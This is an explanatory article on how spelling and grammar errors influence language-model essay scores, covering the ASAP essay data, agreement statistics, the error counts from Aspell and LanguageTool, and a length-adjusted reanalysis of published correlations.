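# Spelling and grammar errors in language-model judgements of writing: their effect on scores, and how to separate it from content

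## What is a surface error, and when does it confound a judgement?

Automated essay scoring is the marking of student writing by software. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) dates the first such system to 1966. Most later systems learned from essays that people had already marked. A large language model can score essays without that training. A teacher or testing company gives it the essay, the marking criteria and a request for a score, and it returns a number, usually with an explanation. A language model asked to score, rank or comment on a text is called a model judge. Student essays often contain spelling and grammar errors, and a model judge may give a lower score because of them. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether this is correct marking or a measurement fault.

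Here is an invented answer to a reading question about the failed plan to moor airships to the Empire State Building, in two versions.

> The builders wanted airships to dock on top of the Empire State Building, but the wind was too strong. An airship tied by its nose would swing around the mast. Docking was also dangerous, because some airships carried a gas that burns, and there were crowds in the street below.

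> The builders wanted airships to dock on top of the Empire state Building, but the wind was too strong. An airship tied by it's nose would swing around the mast. It was also dangerus, because some airships carried a gas that burns, and there was crowds in the street below.

These answers are matched versions, meaning two versions of one text that differ only in the feature under test, in this case four errors. If the question tests whether students understood the passage, both answers deserve the same mark, since both give the wind and the burning gas as reasons, but if it tests written English, the one without the errors deserves a higher mark.

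The four slips are surface errors. A surface error is a departure from standard spelling, grammar, punctuation or capitalisation that an editor could correct without changing the content. Content is the text's claims, reasons and evidence, and how far the writer develops them. If the student had written that the wind was too weak, that would be a content error, because correcting it would change the claim. The distinction is less clear when a text has many errors. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, randomly substituted, deleted and inserted characters in students' answers at rates of 5 to 50 per cent. From about 40 per cent, the texts began to look like random strings, and a reader could no longer make out the claims.

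Text length matters when counting errors. The flawed answer has four errors in 50 words, or 8 per 100 words. A 400-word essay with 16 errors has four times as many errors but half the rate, 4 per 100 words. *StudentSim* (2026), a study of language models that imitate individual learners, also reports errors per 100 words, but its total includes style and whitespace problems, some of which are not surface errors.

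A grader normally works from a rubric, a set of written criteria for the marks. The assessment glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) distinguishes holistic scoring, which judges overall performance, from analytic scoring, which marks each important dimension separately. A holistic score is therefore one score for the whole text, while a trait score covers one aspect, such as content, organisation or conventions (the usual rubric word for spelling, grammar, punctuation and capitalisation). An essay with a holistic score of 4 out of 6 may have good ideas and bad spelling, or the reverse. Trait scores separate the two unless the grader's opinion of one trait influences the mark for another, which is known as the halo effect.

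### When errors belong in the mark

Test designers call what a test is meant to measure the construct. A feature is construct-irrelevant when it affects the score but is not part of the construct. For example, a history examiner who marks down an answer for untidy handwriting is measuring penmanship as well as history.

Whether a surface error confounds a judgement depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) deals with national exams that mark punctuation as one category and orthography and morphology as another, so a student who misspells words loses marks for something the examiners set out to measure. Walsh and Ivan worked with a situational judgement test. One item describes two friends who lead a group project and fall out over a strict schedule, and asks how they could have planned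 it better with the group. A good answer shows collaboration, so spelling and grammar are construct-irrelevant. Walsh and Ivan point out that these features are relevant in tests of writing or language proficiency.

Both cases occur in the data set that researchers use most. It comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition in which the Hewlett Foundation invited companies and programmers to build software that matched human marks on essays from US state assessments. The public part holds about 13,000 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 (roughly ages 12 to 16), in eight sets, each with its own task and rubric. Two people marked most essays, and some had a third marker. The essay counts below come from Kundu and Barbosa, and the account of what the marks cover in sets 2 to 6 comes from Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), which disputes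 the claim that software matched human markers in the competition.

| Set | Task | Grade | Essays | What the human marks cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument about the usefulness of computers | 8 | 1,783 | One holistic score, 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Argument | 10 | 1,800 | One score for ideas, content, organisation, style and voice; another for conventions |
| 3–6 | Response to a reading passage | 8 or 10 | 7,103 | Understanding of the passage |
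| 7 | Story about patience | 7 | 1,569 | Trait scores for ideas, organisation, style and conventions |
| 8 | Story | 10 | 723 | Trait scores |

Perelman reproduces the scoring notes for the airship question, the task of set 6, which list obstacles a student might name, including violent air currents, flammable gases and laws against airships in the area. If a model judge takes one point off the flawed answer, the deduction is a mistake under the set 6 rubric, because the answer names the same obstacles as the clean one. The same deduction would be correct in the conventions score of set 2, which is meant to penalize such errors. More than half of the ASAP essays are in sets 3 to 6, so a study that pools all eight sets and reports one average "effect of errors" mixes penalties required by the rubric with penalties ruled out by it.

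Many requests to model judges are vaguer than any of these rubrics. "Rate the quality of this essay from 1 to 10" does not specify whether quality includes spelling, so a penalty for misspelling is neither right nor wrong until someone decides what the score should measure. Even a content score can legitimately drop if errors make a reason unreadable, because a grader cannot give credit for it. Four slips in 50 words are far too few to have that effect.

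ASAP's official human score is calculated differently across essay sets, which matters when it is used as a benchmark. According to Perelman, it combines the two raters' marks in set 1, is the first rater's mark alone in set 2, and is the higher of the two in sets 3 to 6. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that the organisers also replaced names of people and places with placeholders such as @PERSON1. Because set 1 came with only a holistic score, researchers often use ASAP++, a later extension in which one annotator per essay added trait scores from 1 to 6, including one for conventions.

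### Three statistics for comparing scores

Pearson's correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The two human raters' scores on ASAP set 1 correlate at 0.72.

Quadratic weighted kappa measures whether two raters give the same scores, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce. It counts a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points weighs nine times as much as a gap of one:

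κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²·O(i,j) / Σ(i − j)²·E(i,j)

O(i,j) is the share of essays that one rater scored i and the other scored j. E(i,j) is the share expected if each rater kept the same distribution of scores but assigned them to essays at random. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

A model's scores can correlate with a human rater's without matching them closely. Mathew and colleagues compared Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with the first human rater on set 1 and found a correlation of 0.57 but a kappa of only 0.30. The model put the essays in a moderately similar order, but its scores differed from the rater's by about 1.25 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. This matters for studying errors because a penalty applied equally to every essay doesn't change the correlation, *r*. If a judge took exactly one point off every essay, its scores would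 still correlate perfectly with its own unpenalised scores.

The standardised mean difference, or Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread (the standard deviation), which makes results from a 6-point scale and a 30-point scale comparable. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kundu and Barbosa found that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, gave set 1 essays an average of 1.90, while the first human rater gave them 4.26. The gap of 2.36 points, divided by a spread of about 0.71, gives a *d* of −3.3, far beyond the threshold for a large difference. With matched versions of a text, *d* compares the scores of the two versions. Some researchers then divide by the spread of the score *differences* rather than the scores, which can give a very different number from the same data, so a reported *d* should come with its formula.

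### How errors and content get entangled

A confound varies along with the factor under study and can produce the difference attributed to that factor. Surface errors can confound a judgement in three ways, and each requires different evidence.

One confound is the direct penalty, where errors lower a score that should reflect content alone. For example, the flawed airship answer might get a 2 for comprehension while the clean one gets a 3. To establish that the errors caused the lower score, we have to change only the errors and see whether the score changes.

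In real essays, errors tend to occur alongside weaker content because both depend on the writer's skill. A student with more practice, reading or time tends to spell better and argue better. Errors and content may each affect the score, but essays with many errors will on average get lower scores even from a judge that ignores spelling completely.

A little algebra shows the size of the problem. Measure skill and error rate in standard deviations. Let one unit of skill improve content by *c* and reduce the error rate by *e*, let the judge give *a* points per unit of content and take off *b* points per unit of error rate, and let all other influences be unrelated to one another. A researcher who plots score against error rate will then find a slope of

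−(b + a·c·e)

Only *b* is the penalty, since the other term comes entirely from skill. With *a* = 1, *c* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.5, a judge that takes off nothing for errors (*b* = 0) still gives scores 0.3 points lower for each standard deviation of errors. However many ordinary essays researchers collect, they can't separate the two terms without a good measure of content, and a content mark from a grader who saw the errors may already include the penalty.

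Raw error counts can have the opposite effect, because stronger students write more and so have more room for errors. On set 1, the human scores correlate with essay length at 0.74 and 0.75. Kundu and Barbosa attribute this to skill, arguing that better students get more done in the time allowed and that length itself has no real bearing on the mark. That is plausible, but the same correlations would appear if long essays impressed raters, and the data can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, a count that ignores length can make errors look harmless, or even beneficial, because a long, good essay may contain a dozen scattered slips.

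Matched versions avoid this problem because both texts come from one writer, with one level of skill. ASAP has no such pairs, only each essay as the student wrote it. Mathew and colleagues suspected that human raters forgive small errors in a well-developed essay, but noted in a footnote that no available data set could test this.

Surface errors can also confound comparisons between groups of writers. Suppose students who grew up with English make two errors per 100 words and students who learned it later make six, but their ideas are equally good. A model judge that deducts for errors will give the later learners a lower average, even if it has no information about who wrote each text. An auditor who compares only the two averages might conclude that the judge is biased against non-native writers, when it would deduct just as much for a native speaker's misspellings.

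Whether that gap is bias again depends on the construct. The NCME glossary defines bias as any construct-irrelevant component of a score that affects groups differently, and does not mention the grader's motive. The gap is therefore bias on a reading test, even if the judge reacts only to spelling, but it may be an accurate result on a test of written English. The confound can also hide unequal treatment. If the later learners had better ideas but lost exactly that advantage to an error penalty, the two groups' average scores would match, and an audit that compared only averages would miss that the judge had marked their ideas down.

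## How do Aspell and LanguageTool count errors?

Estimating an error penalty from ordinary essays requires an error count for each essay. Marking every error in ASAP by hand would take months, so researchers use software. Kundu and Barbosa ran two free programs on essays from sets 1 and 7: Aspell, which checks only spelling, and LanguageTool, which also checks grammar, punctuation and style. Each program flags the places where it detects a problem, and the number of flags serves as the error count. A flag on a correct form is a false flag, and an error that gets no flag is a missed error.

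### Aspell

Aspell compares each word with a dictionary and flags any word it doesn't contain. Kundu and Barbosa's count is the number of flagged words. Their dictionary covered American, British and Canadian spelling, so "color" and "colour" both passed.

Most of Aspell's complexity is in the next stage, suggesting corrections, which its manual describes step by step. Given "dangerus", Aspell first converts the word into a code for its approximate sound, using the Metaphone algorithm, which drops most vowels and merges similar consonants. It then collects the dictionary words whose sound codes are within one or two edits of that code, where an edit deletes, inserts or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. It also adds any correction it has on file for a known misspelling, such as "the" for "teh". Aspell scores each candidate with roughly a weighted average of its edit distance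 from the misspelling and the distance between the two sound codes, and lists the lowest scores first. "Dangerous" ranks high because it has the same sound code as "dangerus" and is one letter longer.

Aspell's manual reports a test of version 0.60.8 in which the right word was the first suggestion for 59 per cent of misspellings and among the first ten for 88 per cent. Good suggestions help a writer choose a correction, but they don't affect the error count, because each flag counts the same whatever Aspell suggests. The test also contained only misspelled words, so it can't show how often Aspell flags correct ones.

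The count depends on a dictionary lookup, which wrongly flags names and rare words that are missing from the dictionary and misses real-word errors, where the writer's mistake happens to be another English word. Soni and Thakur (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Automated Grammar Checking in English Language*, give the example "The jury were divided in there opinions". A bigger dictionary reduces the false flags but misses more errors. If it includes "wether", a castrated ram, then "I don't know wether it will rain" is not flagged.

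### LanguageTool

Crossley, Bradfield and Bustamante (2019), in *Using human judgments to examine the validity of automated grammar, syntax*, built the research program GAMET on top of LanguageTool and tested its flags against human judgement. According to the paper, LanguageTool splits a text into sentences and words, groups the words into phrases and labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or past-tense verb. It then compares the result with a large collection of hand-written patterns, each describing one kind of error.

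LanguageTool's *Development Overview* includes a complete rule that matches "bed" or "bat" followed directly by "English" or "attitude" and suggests "bad" as the correction. The rule flags "Sorry for my bed English" but not "Sorry for my bed grammar", because "grammar" isn't in the pattern. Other rules use part-of-speech labels, so each covers many sentences. One matches "has" or "have" followed by the wrong form of a verb, as in "has went".

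LanguageTool's rules describe errors, so it doesn't flag a mistake unless someone has written a rule for it. Rule writers can also add exceptions to prevent false flags, or leave a rule off by default. Two studies that used LanguageTool may therefore have applied different rules, so a study should report the version and settings.

LanguageTool also has a spelling dictionary, which works much like Aspell's, and an optional check for words that people confuse. LanguageTool's *Finding errors using n-gram data* explains this check with the sentence "This is there last chance to escape". An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words. LanguageTool takes the three-word sequences that contain "there" ("This is there", "is there last" and "there last chance") and looks up how probable they are in a large body of text collected by Google. It then replaces "there" with "their" in each sequence and flags "there"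 if the new sequences are more probable.

According to LanguageTool's *Adding n-gram data rules*, the check covers only pairs of words that developers have listed by hand. LanguageTool's *Improved error detection for English*, an undated announcement, reports a detection rate of over 75 per cent for mix-ups between pairs such as "their" and "there". But a copy of LanguageTool on a researcher's own computer lacks the n-gram data, which take up several gigabytes, unless the researcher downloads them separately. Kundu and Barbosa's description of their set-up gives the version as 6.1 but does not mention the n-gram data.

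### One sentence through both programs

Here is an invented sentence with three errors: "there" for "their", the misspelling "dangerus", and a missing "the" before it.

> Nkemdirim says this is there last chance to leave dangerus airship.

The table shows what each program should do with it, based on how the program works. The results of a particular version might differ if it has an extra rule or an extra name in its dictionary.

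| Item | Aspell | LanguageTool without n-gram data | LanguageTool with n-gram data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dangerus" | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| "Nkemdirim", a correctly spelled name | False flag | False flag | False flag |
| "there" for "their" | Missed | Missed | Hit |
| Missing "the" | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total flags | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With the n-gram data, LanguageTool's total matches the true number of errors, but only because its false flag on the name offsets its failure to flag the missing "the". Judging a checker therefore requires both precision, the share of flags that mark true errors, and recall, the share of true errors that get a flag. On this sentence, LanguageTool with the n-gram data scores 2/3 on both, while Aspell has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

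If we know both figures for a type of writing, we can estimate the true number of errors from the flags:

true errors ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the number of flags by the checker's precision removes the false flags, and dividing the result by its recall adds back the missed errors. For example, 12 flags at a precision of 0.8 contain about 9.6 true errors. At a recall of 0.6, the text has about 16 errors in total.

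### Which flags mark errors at all?

LanguageTool sorts its flags under many labels, which Kundu and Barbosa combined into five categories.

| Category | LanguageTool labels included | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Compounding, typos | "a peice of pie" |
| Grammar | Grammar, confused words, collocations, nonstandard phrases, miscellaneous | "He go to the store yesterday" |
| Style | Style, typography, redundancy, British English | "He personally went there himself" |
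| Punctuation | Punctuation | "Sharon and Sue, went into the office" |
| Capitalisation | Casing | "I live in new york" |

Most style flags don't meet the definition of a surface error. "He personally went there himself" is wordy, but it breaks no rule of spelling, grammar, punctuation or capitalisation. "Colour" is standard spelling in Britain, so it is an error only if the task requires American spelling. Crossley and colleagues asked two trained raters whether each flag was accurate and whether the problem would disturb an expert reader. Of 99 style flags in essays by learners of English, the raters accepted 28 as accurate and were uncertain about the other 71. They thought only one of the 99 would disturb a reader.

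Dropping the whole style category would still discard some real errors. Kundu and Barbosa's example of a typography error is a sentence in randomly mixed capitals, which a teacher would correct. In GAMET, typography includes missing capitals, missing commas and missing possessive apostrophes. The other categories contain doubtful cases too. The example of a compounding error is "I'm working full time", which many style guides accept without a hyphen, and one collocation example changes "Open your books at page 6" to "to page 6", although "at" is normal in British English. Regional and dialect forms raise the same difficulty. It is safer to decide rule by rule, after looking at a sample of what each rule flags.

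LanguageTool's labels also affect what a "spelling count" includes. It classes "Their going to the park" under confused words, and so under grammar, although many teachers would call it a spelling mistake. A researcher who reports only the spelling category leaves out the real-word errors that LanguageTool found.

### How accurate are the counts?

Crossley and colleagues tested LanguageTool 3.2 on 100 essays by high-school students in Arizona, about 60 per cent of whom described themselves as native speakers. Raters who checked each of the program's 1,036 flags judged 918 (89 per cent) accurate. But only 585 flags (57 per cent) matched errors that two experts had marked in the same essays for an earlier study.

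Much of the gap comes from quotation marks. LanguageTool flagged straight quotation marks 185 times because its rules call for curly ones. The raters accepted these flags as technically accurate but agreed that no reader would care. They made up nearly a fifth of the "errors" in these essays, and converting the quotation marks before the count would have removed them. Another 124 flags marked genuine, noticeable mistakes that the experts had missed, mostly in spelling, such as "where as" for "whereas".

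LanguageTool missed far more errors than the experts did, failing to flag 1,872 of those they had marked (a recall of 0.24). About half of the missed errors were in punctuation, and another 245 involved missing, repeated or misplaced words.

Precision and recall have to come from the same comparison. With the experts' marking as the standard for both, 1,036 × 0.57 ÷ 0.24 gives about 2,460 errors, close to the number the experts found. Combining the 89 per cent from the flag-by-flag check with the recall of 0.24 would give more than 3,800. The flag-by-flag check counts straight quotation marks as errors, but the experts' marking does not.

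Thewissen (2024), in *Automatic annotation of learner errors*, reports a newer test, of LanguageTool 5.9 on 223 texts by learners of English that researchers had already marked by hand. The results differ sharply between types of error:

| Type of error | Precision | Recall | Correlation with the manual count per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Grammar | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
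| Typographical (capitals, commas, apostrophes) | 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.24 |

For spelling, false flags and missed errors almost cancel out, so the total is about right even though nearly a third of the flags are wrong. For grammar, the formula gives 0.49 ÷ 0.05, or almost ten true errors for every flag. The grammar counts still correlate moderately with the manual counts (0.62), so a researcher could use them to compare texts roughly, but not to state how many grammar errors a text contains.

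The typographical result conflicts with the earlier study. Crossley and colleagues' raters accepted 93 per cent of the typographical flags in a second set of essays, 480 from the TOEFL test of English as a foreign language. The difference in method probably explains part of the conflict. A rater who sees a flag on a missing comma may well agree with it, while an annotator working from a clean page may not mark the comma at all. Human annotators also disagree with one another. Thewissen reports that a second annotator's agreement with the first, measured by kappa, was 0.87 when the second could see the first's corrections and between 0.61 and 0.76 when they were hidden.

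Accuracy also depends on who wrote the text. Crossley and colleagues found that raters accepted 80 per cent of the grammar flags in the TOEFL essays but 53 per cent in the high-school essays. At these rates, ten grammar flags represent about eight real errors in the TOEFL essays and five in the high-school essays, not counting errors the software missed. Comparing raw flag counts between two such groups would therefore be misleading. Crossley and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because learners make more of the common errors that software recognises easily.

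Neither study tested LanguageTool 6.1 or ASAP essays. Kundu and Barbosa did their own check by reading Aspell's flags in about ten essays and comparing the two programs' spelling counts. The counts correlate at 0.95 on set 1 and 0.75 on set 7, and Kundu and Barbosa concluded that inaccurate counts were unlikely to explain their results. Agreement between the programs is weak support for this, because both rely on a dictionary and so make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging unfamiliar names and missing errors that form real words. The totals also differ more than the correlations suggest, with LanguageTool averaging 6.2 spelling flags per essay on set 7 and Aspell 4.1.

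### Other ways to detect errors

With hand-written rules, a researcher can see why each flag appeared. Soni and Thakur contrast them with machine-learned checkers, which learn patterns from corrected texts and need no rule for each error. The decisions of machine-learned checkers are harder to explain.

Wang and Yuan (2024) tested one such model, SeqTagger, on writing by Japanese university students. Compared with an expert's corrections, its corrections had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.20. Counting errors is easier than correcting them because the model only has to locate each error. When SeqTagger was scored on location alone, with some errors excluded, precision rose to 0.98 and recall to 0.43, so its flags were almost always right but it missed more than half of the errors.

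*Transformer-Based Real-Word Spelling Error Feedback with Configurable Confusion Sets* (Zesch, Gardner and Bexte, 2025) addresses real-word errors by using a neural language model to choose between words that people confuse. Teachers can edit the lists of these words, for instance to add a pair that their class keeps mixing up. The paper reports a good balance between missed errors and false alarms.

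A large language model can also count errors. A program sends it one sentence at a time, asks for a corrected version, compares the two versions and counts the changes. With Llama 3.3, errors per 100 words in 100 essays by Japanese university students correlated at 0.94 with the counts of two human annotators. Precision was 0.96 and recall 0.94, far above any LanguageTool result. However, the annotators had trained on essays that GPT-4 had already analysed, so they may have learned to mark errors the way a language model does, which could inflate the agreement. A fairer test would use annotators who had never seen a model's corrections.

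Language models are still the most promising replacement for rule-based checkers, especially for grammar. But a study of model judges should use different models to count errors and to give scores. If one model does both, anything it wrongly treats as an error may both raise the count and lower the score, which would look like a penalty for real errors.

### From flags to errors per 100 words

Kundu and Barbosa's results imply an average of 8.8 Aspell flags per essay on set 1, or 2.1 per 100 words in an essay of 410 words. This rate depends on how the software measures length, because many programs count tokens, which include punctuation marks as well as words. If the 410 were tokens and the essay had only 350 words, the rate would be 2.5 flags per 100 words.

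A study should calculate the error rate for each essay before averaging. Suppose one student makes 10 errors in 100 words and another makes 4 errors in 400. Their rates are 10 and 1 per 100 words, and the average, 5.5, describes the typical student. Pooling the two essays instead gives 14 errors in 500 words, or 2.8 per 100. This figure is lower because the longer essay counts for more, and it describes the typical stretch of text.

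Error rates are unreliable for very short texts. One false flag in a 50-word answer adds 2 errors per 100 words, which is about the average rate for set 1.

ASAP replaces names, numbers and some other words with placeholders such as @PERSON1, which can also cause false flags because no dictionary contains them. A checker may flag the whole string, but one that splits text at symbols and digits will check only the word "PERSON" and accept it. Three flagged placeholders in a 410-word essay add 0.7 errors per 100 words, a third of the average rate. Kundu and Barbosa don't mention removing or masking the placeholders when they describe their error counts, and the sample essays in their prompts still contain @CAPS1 and @NUM1.

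The placeholders can hide errors as well as create them. One of those sample essays contains "I not talking about a real life @CAPS1 talking about the activitys". The placeholder seems to replace a word that the student typed in capitals, perhaps "I'M", so nobody can check its original spelling. The placeholder also interrupts the sentence, which may stop a grammar rule from matching.

False flags on placeholders would affect some students more than others. Essays that mention particular people, places and numbers contain more placeholders, and specific details earn credit under the set 1 rubric. Good essays could therefore get higher error counts because they include those details. Researchers can guard against this by replacing each placeholder with a common word of the right kind, such as "Anna" for @PERSON1, before running the checker, or by discarding any flag that touches a placeholder.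 Either way, they should report how many flags this removed.

### Why a noisy count makes the penalty look smaller

Suppose a model judge takes off points for errors, and a researcher compares its scores with LanguageTool's flags. Some essays have many flags because they contain unusual names, and others have few because the program missed many of their errors. Essays with many flags and essays with few therefore differ less in true errors than the counts suggest, so their scores differ less than they would if the counts were accurate, which statisticians call attenuation.

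The size of the effect depends on ρ, the correlation between the measured error rate and the true one. The slope of score against true error rate, with the rate in standard deviations, was −(*b* + *a*·*c*·*e*), where *b* is the penalty and the other term comes from the writer's skill. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to everything else that affects the score, the researcher will instead find

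−ρ · (*b* + *a*·*c*·*e*)

Thewissen's correlations can be used for a rough estimate of the loss, although they are for counts per text, not rates. Suppose the score falls by 0.5 points for each standard deviation of true errors in each category. With LanguageTool's counts, the measured drop would be about 0.44 points for spelling, 0.31 for grammar and 0.12 for typographical errors. A reader might conclude that spelling errors affect the judge's scores most, when the figures differ only because LanguageTool measures spelling best.

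The way to correct this is to mark a sample of the essays by hand, work out ρ and divide the slope by it. For grammar, 0.31 ÷ 0.62 restores the original 0.5. Collecting more essays doesn't help, because a larger sample only estimates the biased slope more precisely.

The distortion can change direction if a study reports points per flag. If a checker had no false flags but found exactly half of the errors in every essay, a judge that takes off 0.1 points per error would seem to take off 0.2 points per flag, because each flag would stand for two errors. The formula also fails when the checker's mistakes depend on the quality of the essay, for example if students who include specific details get more false flags. That can shrink the apparent penalty much further, or even make errors look beneficial.

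Noise causes a different problem when a researcher uses the error count to make two groups of writers comparable. In the earlier example, native speakers make two errors per 100 words and later learners make six. If the judge takes off 0.1 points for each error per 100 words, the penalty creates a gap of 0.4 points. Suppose the measured rates are right on average in both groups, but a fifth of their variation within each group is random noise. A standard regression that adjusts for the measured rate then removes only four-fifths of the gap, or 0.32 points. The other 0.08 points would look like bias against the later learners, although the judge treats everyone's errors alike.

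## Do essays with more errors get lower scores?

Researchers can compare error counts with scores on essays that students have already written, without collecting new ones. Kundu and Barbosa did this for GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, both now long out of date, and concluded that models penalise errors while human raters overlook them. However, they did not adjust their error counts for essay length, which may explain much of the difference between the models and the human raters.

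### Raw counts and scores

Kundu and Barbosa gave each model the question, the official rubric and one essay at a time, and asked for a score with an explanation. They did this for every essay in ASAP sets 1 (the argument about computers) and 7 (the story about patience), and later repeated this with Llama 3. The table shows how closely each scorer's marks correlate with the number of misspellings Aspell found and the number of grammar errors LanguageTool found.

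| Scorer | Set 1, misspellings | Set 1, grammar | Set 7, misspellings | Set 7, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Human rater 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Llama 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.05 |

Essays with more misspellings got slightly higher marks from people and slightly lower marks from GPT-3.5. All of these relationships are weak. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores associated with the error count, is about 2 per cent for the first human rater on set 1 and 6 per cent for GPT-3.5 on set 7. Llama 2's correlation of 0.04 on set 1 is indistinguishable from zero.

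The sign of the correlation can also depend on which program counts the misspellings. On set 7, Llama 2's scores correlate at −0.10 with Aspell's count but at +0.08 with LanguageTool's, and Llama 3's correlation moves from −0.13 to +0.01. The correlations for GPT-3.5 and the human raters have the same sign with either program.

Kundu and Barbosa take the negative correlations as a sign that GPT-3.5 finds mistakes and adjusts its scores as the rubric requires. They suggest that human raters have trouble doing this consistently, or overlook small mistakes in favour of overall quality. Their explanation fits the set 7 rubric, which gives 3 of its 15 points to conventions. But the set 1 rubric doesn't mention spelling or grammar. It covers the writer's position, reasons, details, organisation, fluency and awareness of the audience. Raters who ignored misspellings in set 1 were therefore following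 the rubric, and GPT-3.5 went beyond it if it took marks off for them.

GPT-3.5 graded everything severely, so its low scores are not evidence that it was especially severe about errors. On set 7, it gave an average of 0.59 out of 3 for conventions, while the first human rater gave 2.17. The gap was about the same for style, where GPT-3.5 averaged 0.37 and the rater 1.99.

### Longer essays contain more of everything

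Long essays have more room for errors and also get higher marks, so a raw count can make errors look beneficial. This affects some scorers more than others. On set 1, length correlates at 0.74 with the first human rater's scores, 0.66 with Llama 2's, 0.53 with Llama 3's and only 0.20 with GPT-3.5's. Kundu and Barbosa counted joining words such as "and", "but" and "so", which correlate at 0.50 with the first rater's scores, probably because longer essays contain more of them.

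In the same essays, the ASAP++ marks for conventions correlate at just −0.05 with the raw Aspell count, even though the annotator had to judge spelling and presumably noticed the misspellings. So a correlation near zero, or even slightly above it, can't show that a marker overlooked them.

A partial correlation deals with this by estimating how closely two quantities vary together among essays of the same length. With *S* for score, *N* for the number of errors and *L* for length, the formula is

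r(S,N at fixed L) = [r(S,N) − r(S,L)·r(N,L)] / √[(1 − r(S,L)²)·(1 − r(N,L)²)]

Kundu and Barbosa report the correlations of scores with errors and with length, but not r(N,L), the correlation between errors and length. If we assume that it is 0.4, the calculation for the first human rater on set 1 is

(0.14 − 0.74 × 0.4) / √[(1 − 0.74²)·(1 − 0.4²)] = −0.156 / 0.616 = −0.25

The rater's correlation has changed from positive to negative. The next table shows each scorer's results on set 1, with 0.2 as an alternative assumption.

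| Scorer | Raw correlation with misspellings | At fixed length, if r(N,L) = 0.2 | At fixed length, if r(N,L) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 1 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| Llama 2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3 | −0.14 | −0.30 | −0.45 |

The conclusion depends on a number that the paper doesn't report. If it is 0.4, the contrast between the human rater and GPT-3.5 nearly disappears, but if it is 0.2, the contrast remains and the human rater seems indifferent to misspellings. Anyone with the public data could compute the number in minutes.

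We can work out roughly what to expect. If the error rate had nothing to do with length, r(N,L) would equal the average error rate times the spread of lengths, divided by the spread of error counts. Set 1 essays average 8.8 misspellings in 410 words, and their lengths have a standard deviation of 136 words. The effect sizes in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 6.8 for the misspelling counts. This gives

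(8.8 / 410) × 136 / 6.8 ≈ 0.43

The true figure is lower if students who write more also spell better, which seems likely. On set 1, the ASAP++ conventions marks correlate at 0.63 with length, although the annotator's good opinion of long essays may have raised those marks. However, *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of primary-school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with overall quality but only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling. A value between 0.2 and 0.43 is therefore plausible for set 1, and the human rater and GPT-3.5 are equal at about 0.37.

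Set 7 follows the same pattern. If the error rate were constant, r(N,L) would be about 0.49 and the partial correlations for the human rater and GPT-3.5 would both be about −0.28. If r(N,L) were 0.2, the partial correlations would be −0.02 for the human rater and −0.24 for GPT-3.5.

Llama 3 differs from the human rater on set 1 under either assumption. At 0.4, ten more misspellings in an essay of the same length are associated with a score about 0.6 points lower from Llama 3 on the 1-to-6 scale, and about 0.2 points lower from the human rater or GPT-3.5. Kundu and Barbosa claim that models are harder on errors than people are, and the results for Llama 3, the newer model, support this better than those for GPT-3.5, the model they emphasised.

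GPT-3.5's scores also depend more on errors, relative to length, than the human rater's do. If we predict scores from both at once, again with r(N,L) at 0.4, the weight on errors is about a quarter of the weight on length for the human rater and about four-fifths for GPT-3.5. This is mostly because GPT-3.5 gave long essays little extra credit, and much less because it lowered scores more for misspellings.

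### Error rates instead of counts

The error rate is a more natural measure than the count, but Kundu and Barbosa report no correlations for it. Their other figures allow an approximation. On set 1, the standard deviation of the misspelling count is 77 per cent of its average, and for length it is 33 per cent. For small variations, a 1 per cent rise in length changes the rate about as much as a 1 per cent fall in the count, so

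r(score, rate) ≈ [0.77·r(S,N) − 0.33·r(S,L)] / √[0.77² + 0.33² − 2 × 0.77 × 0.33·r(N,L)]

The result is about −0.2 for the human rater and for GPT-3.5, −0.25 for Llama 2 and nearly −0.4 for Llama 3. It hardly changes if r(N,L) is 0.4 instead of 0.2. These figures are rough because the variations in these essays aren't small, but all four are negative, so essays with more misspellings per 100 words tended to get lower scores from the human rater as well as from the models.

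Using the error rate doesn't fully remove the influence of length. If longer essays have lower error rates, a rater who rewards length and ignores spelling will still give lower scores to essays with high rates. Under the 0.2 assumption, for example, the human rater's scores have a correlation of about −0.18 with the error rate, although the partial correlation at fixed length is almost zero.

### Is it right to adjust for length?

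Long essays may get higher marks because they are better or because length itself impresses raters. If the first explanation is right, adjusting for length could remove something the score should reflect. Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. In most of the earlier studies they cite, length and marks correlated at 0.50 to 0.70.

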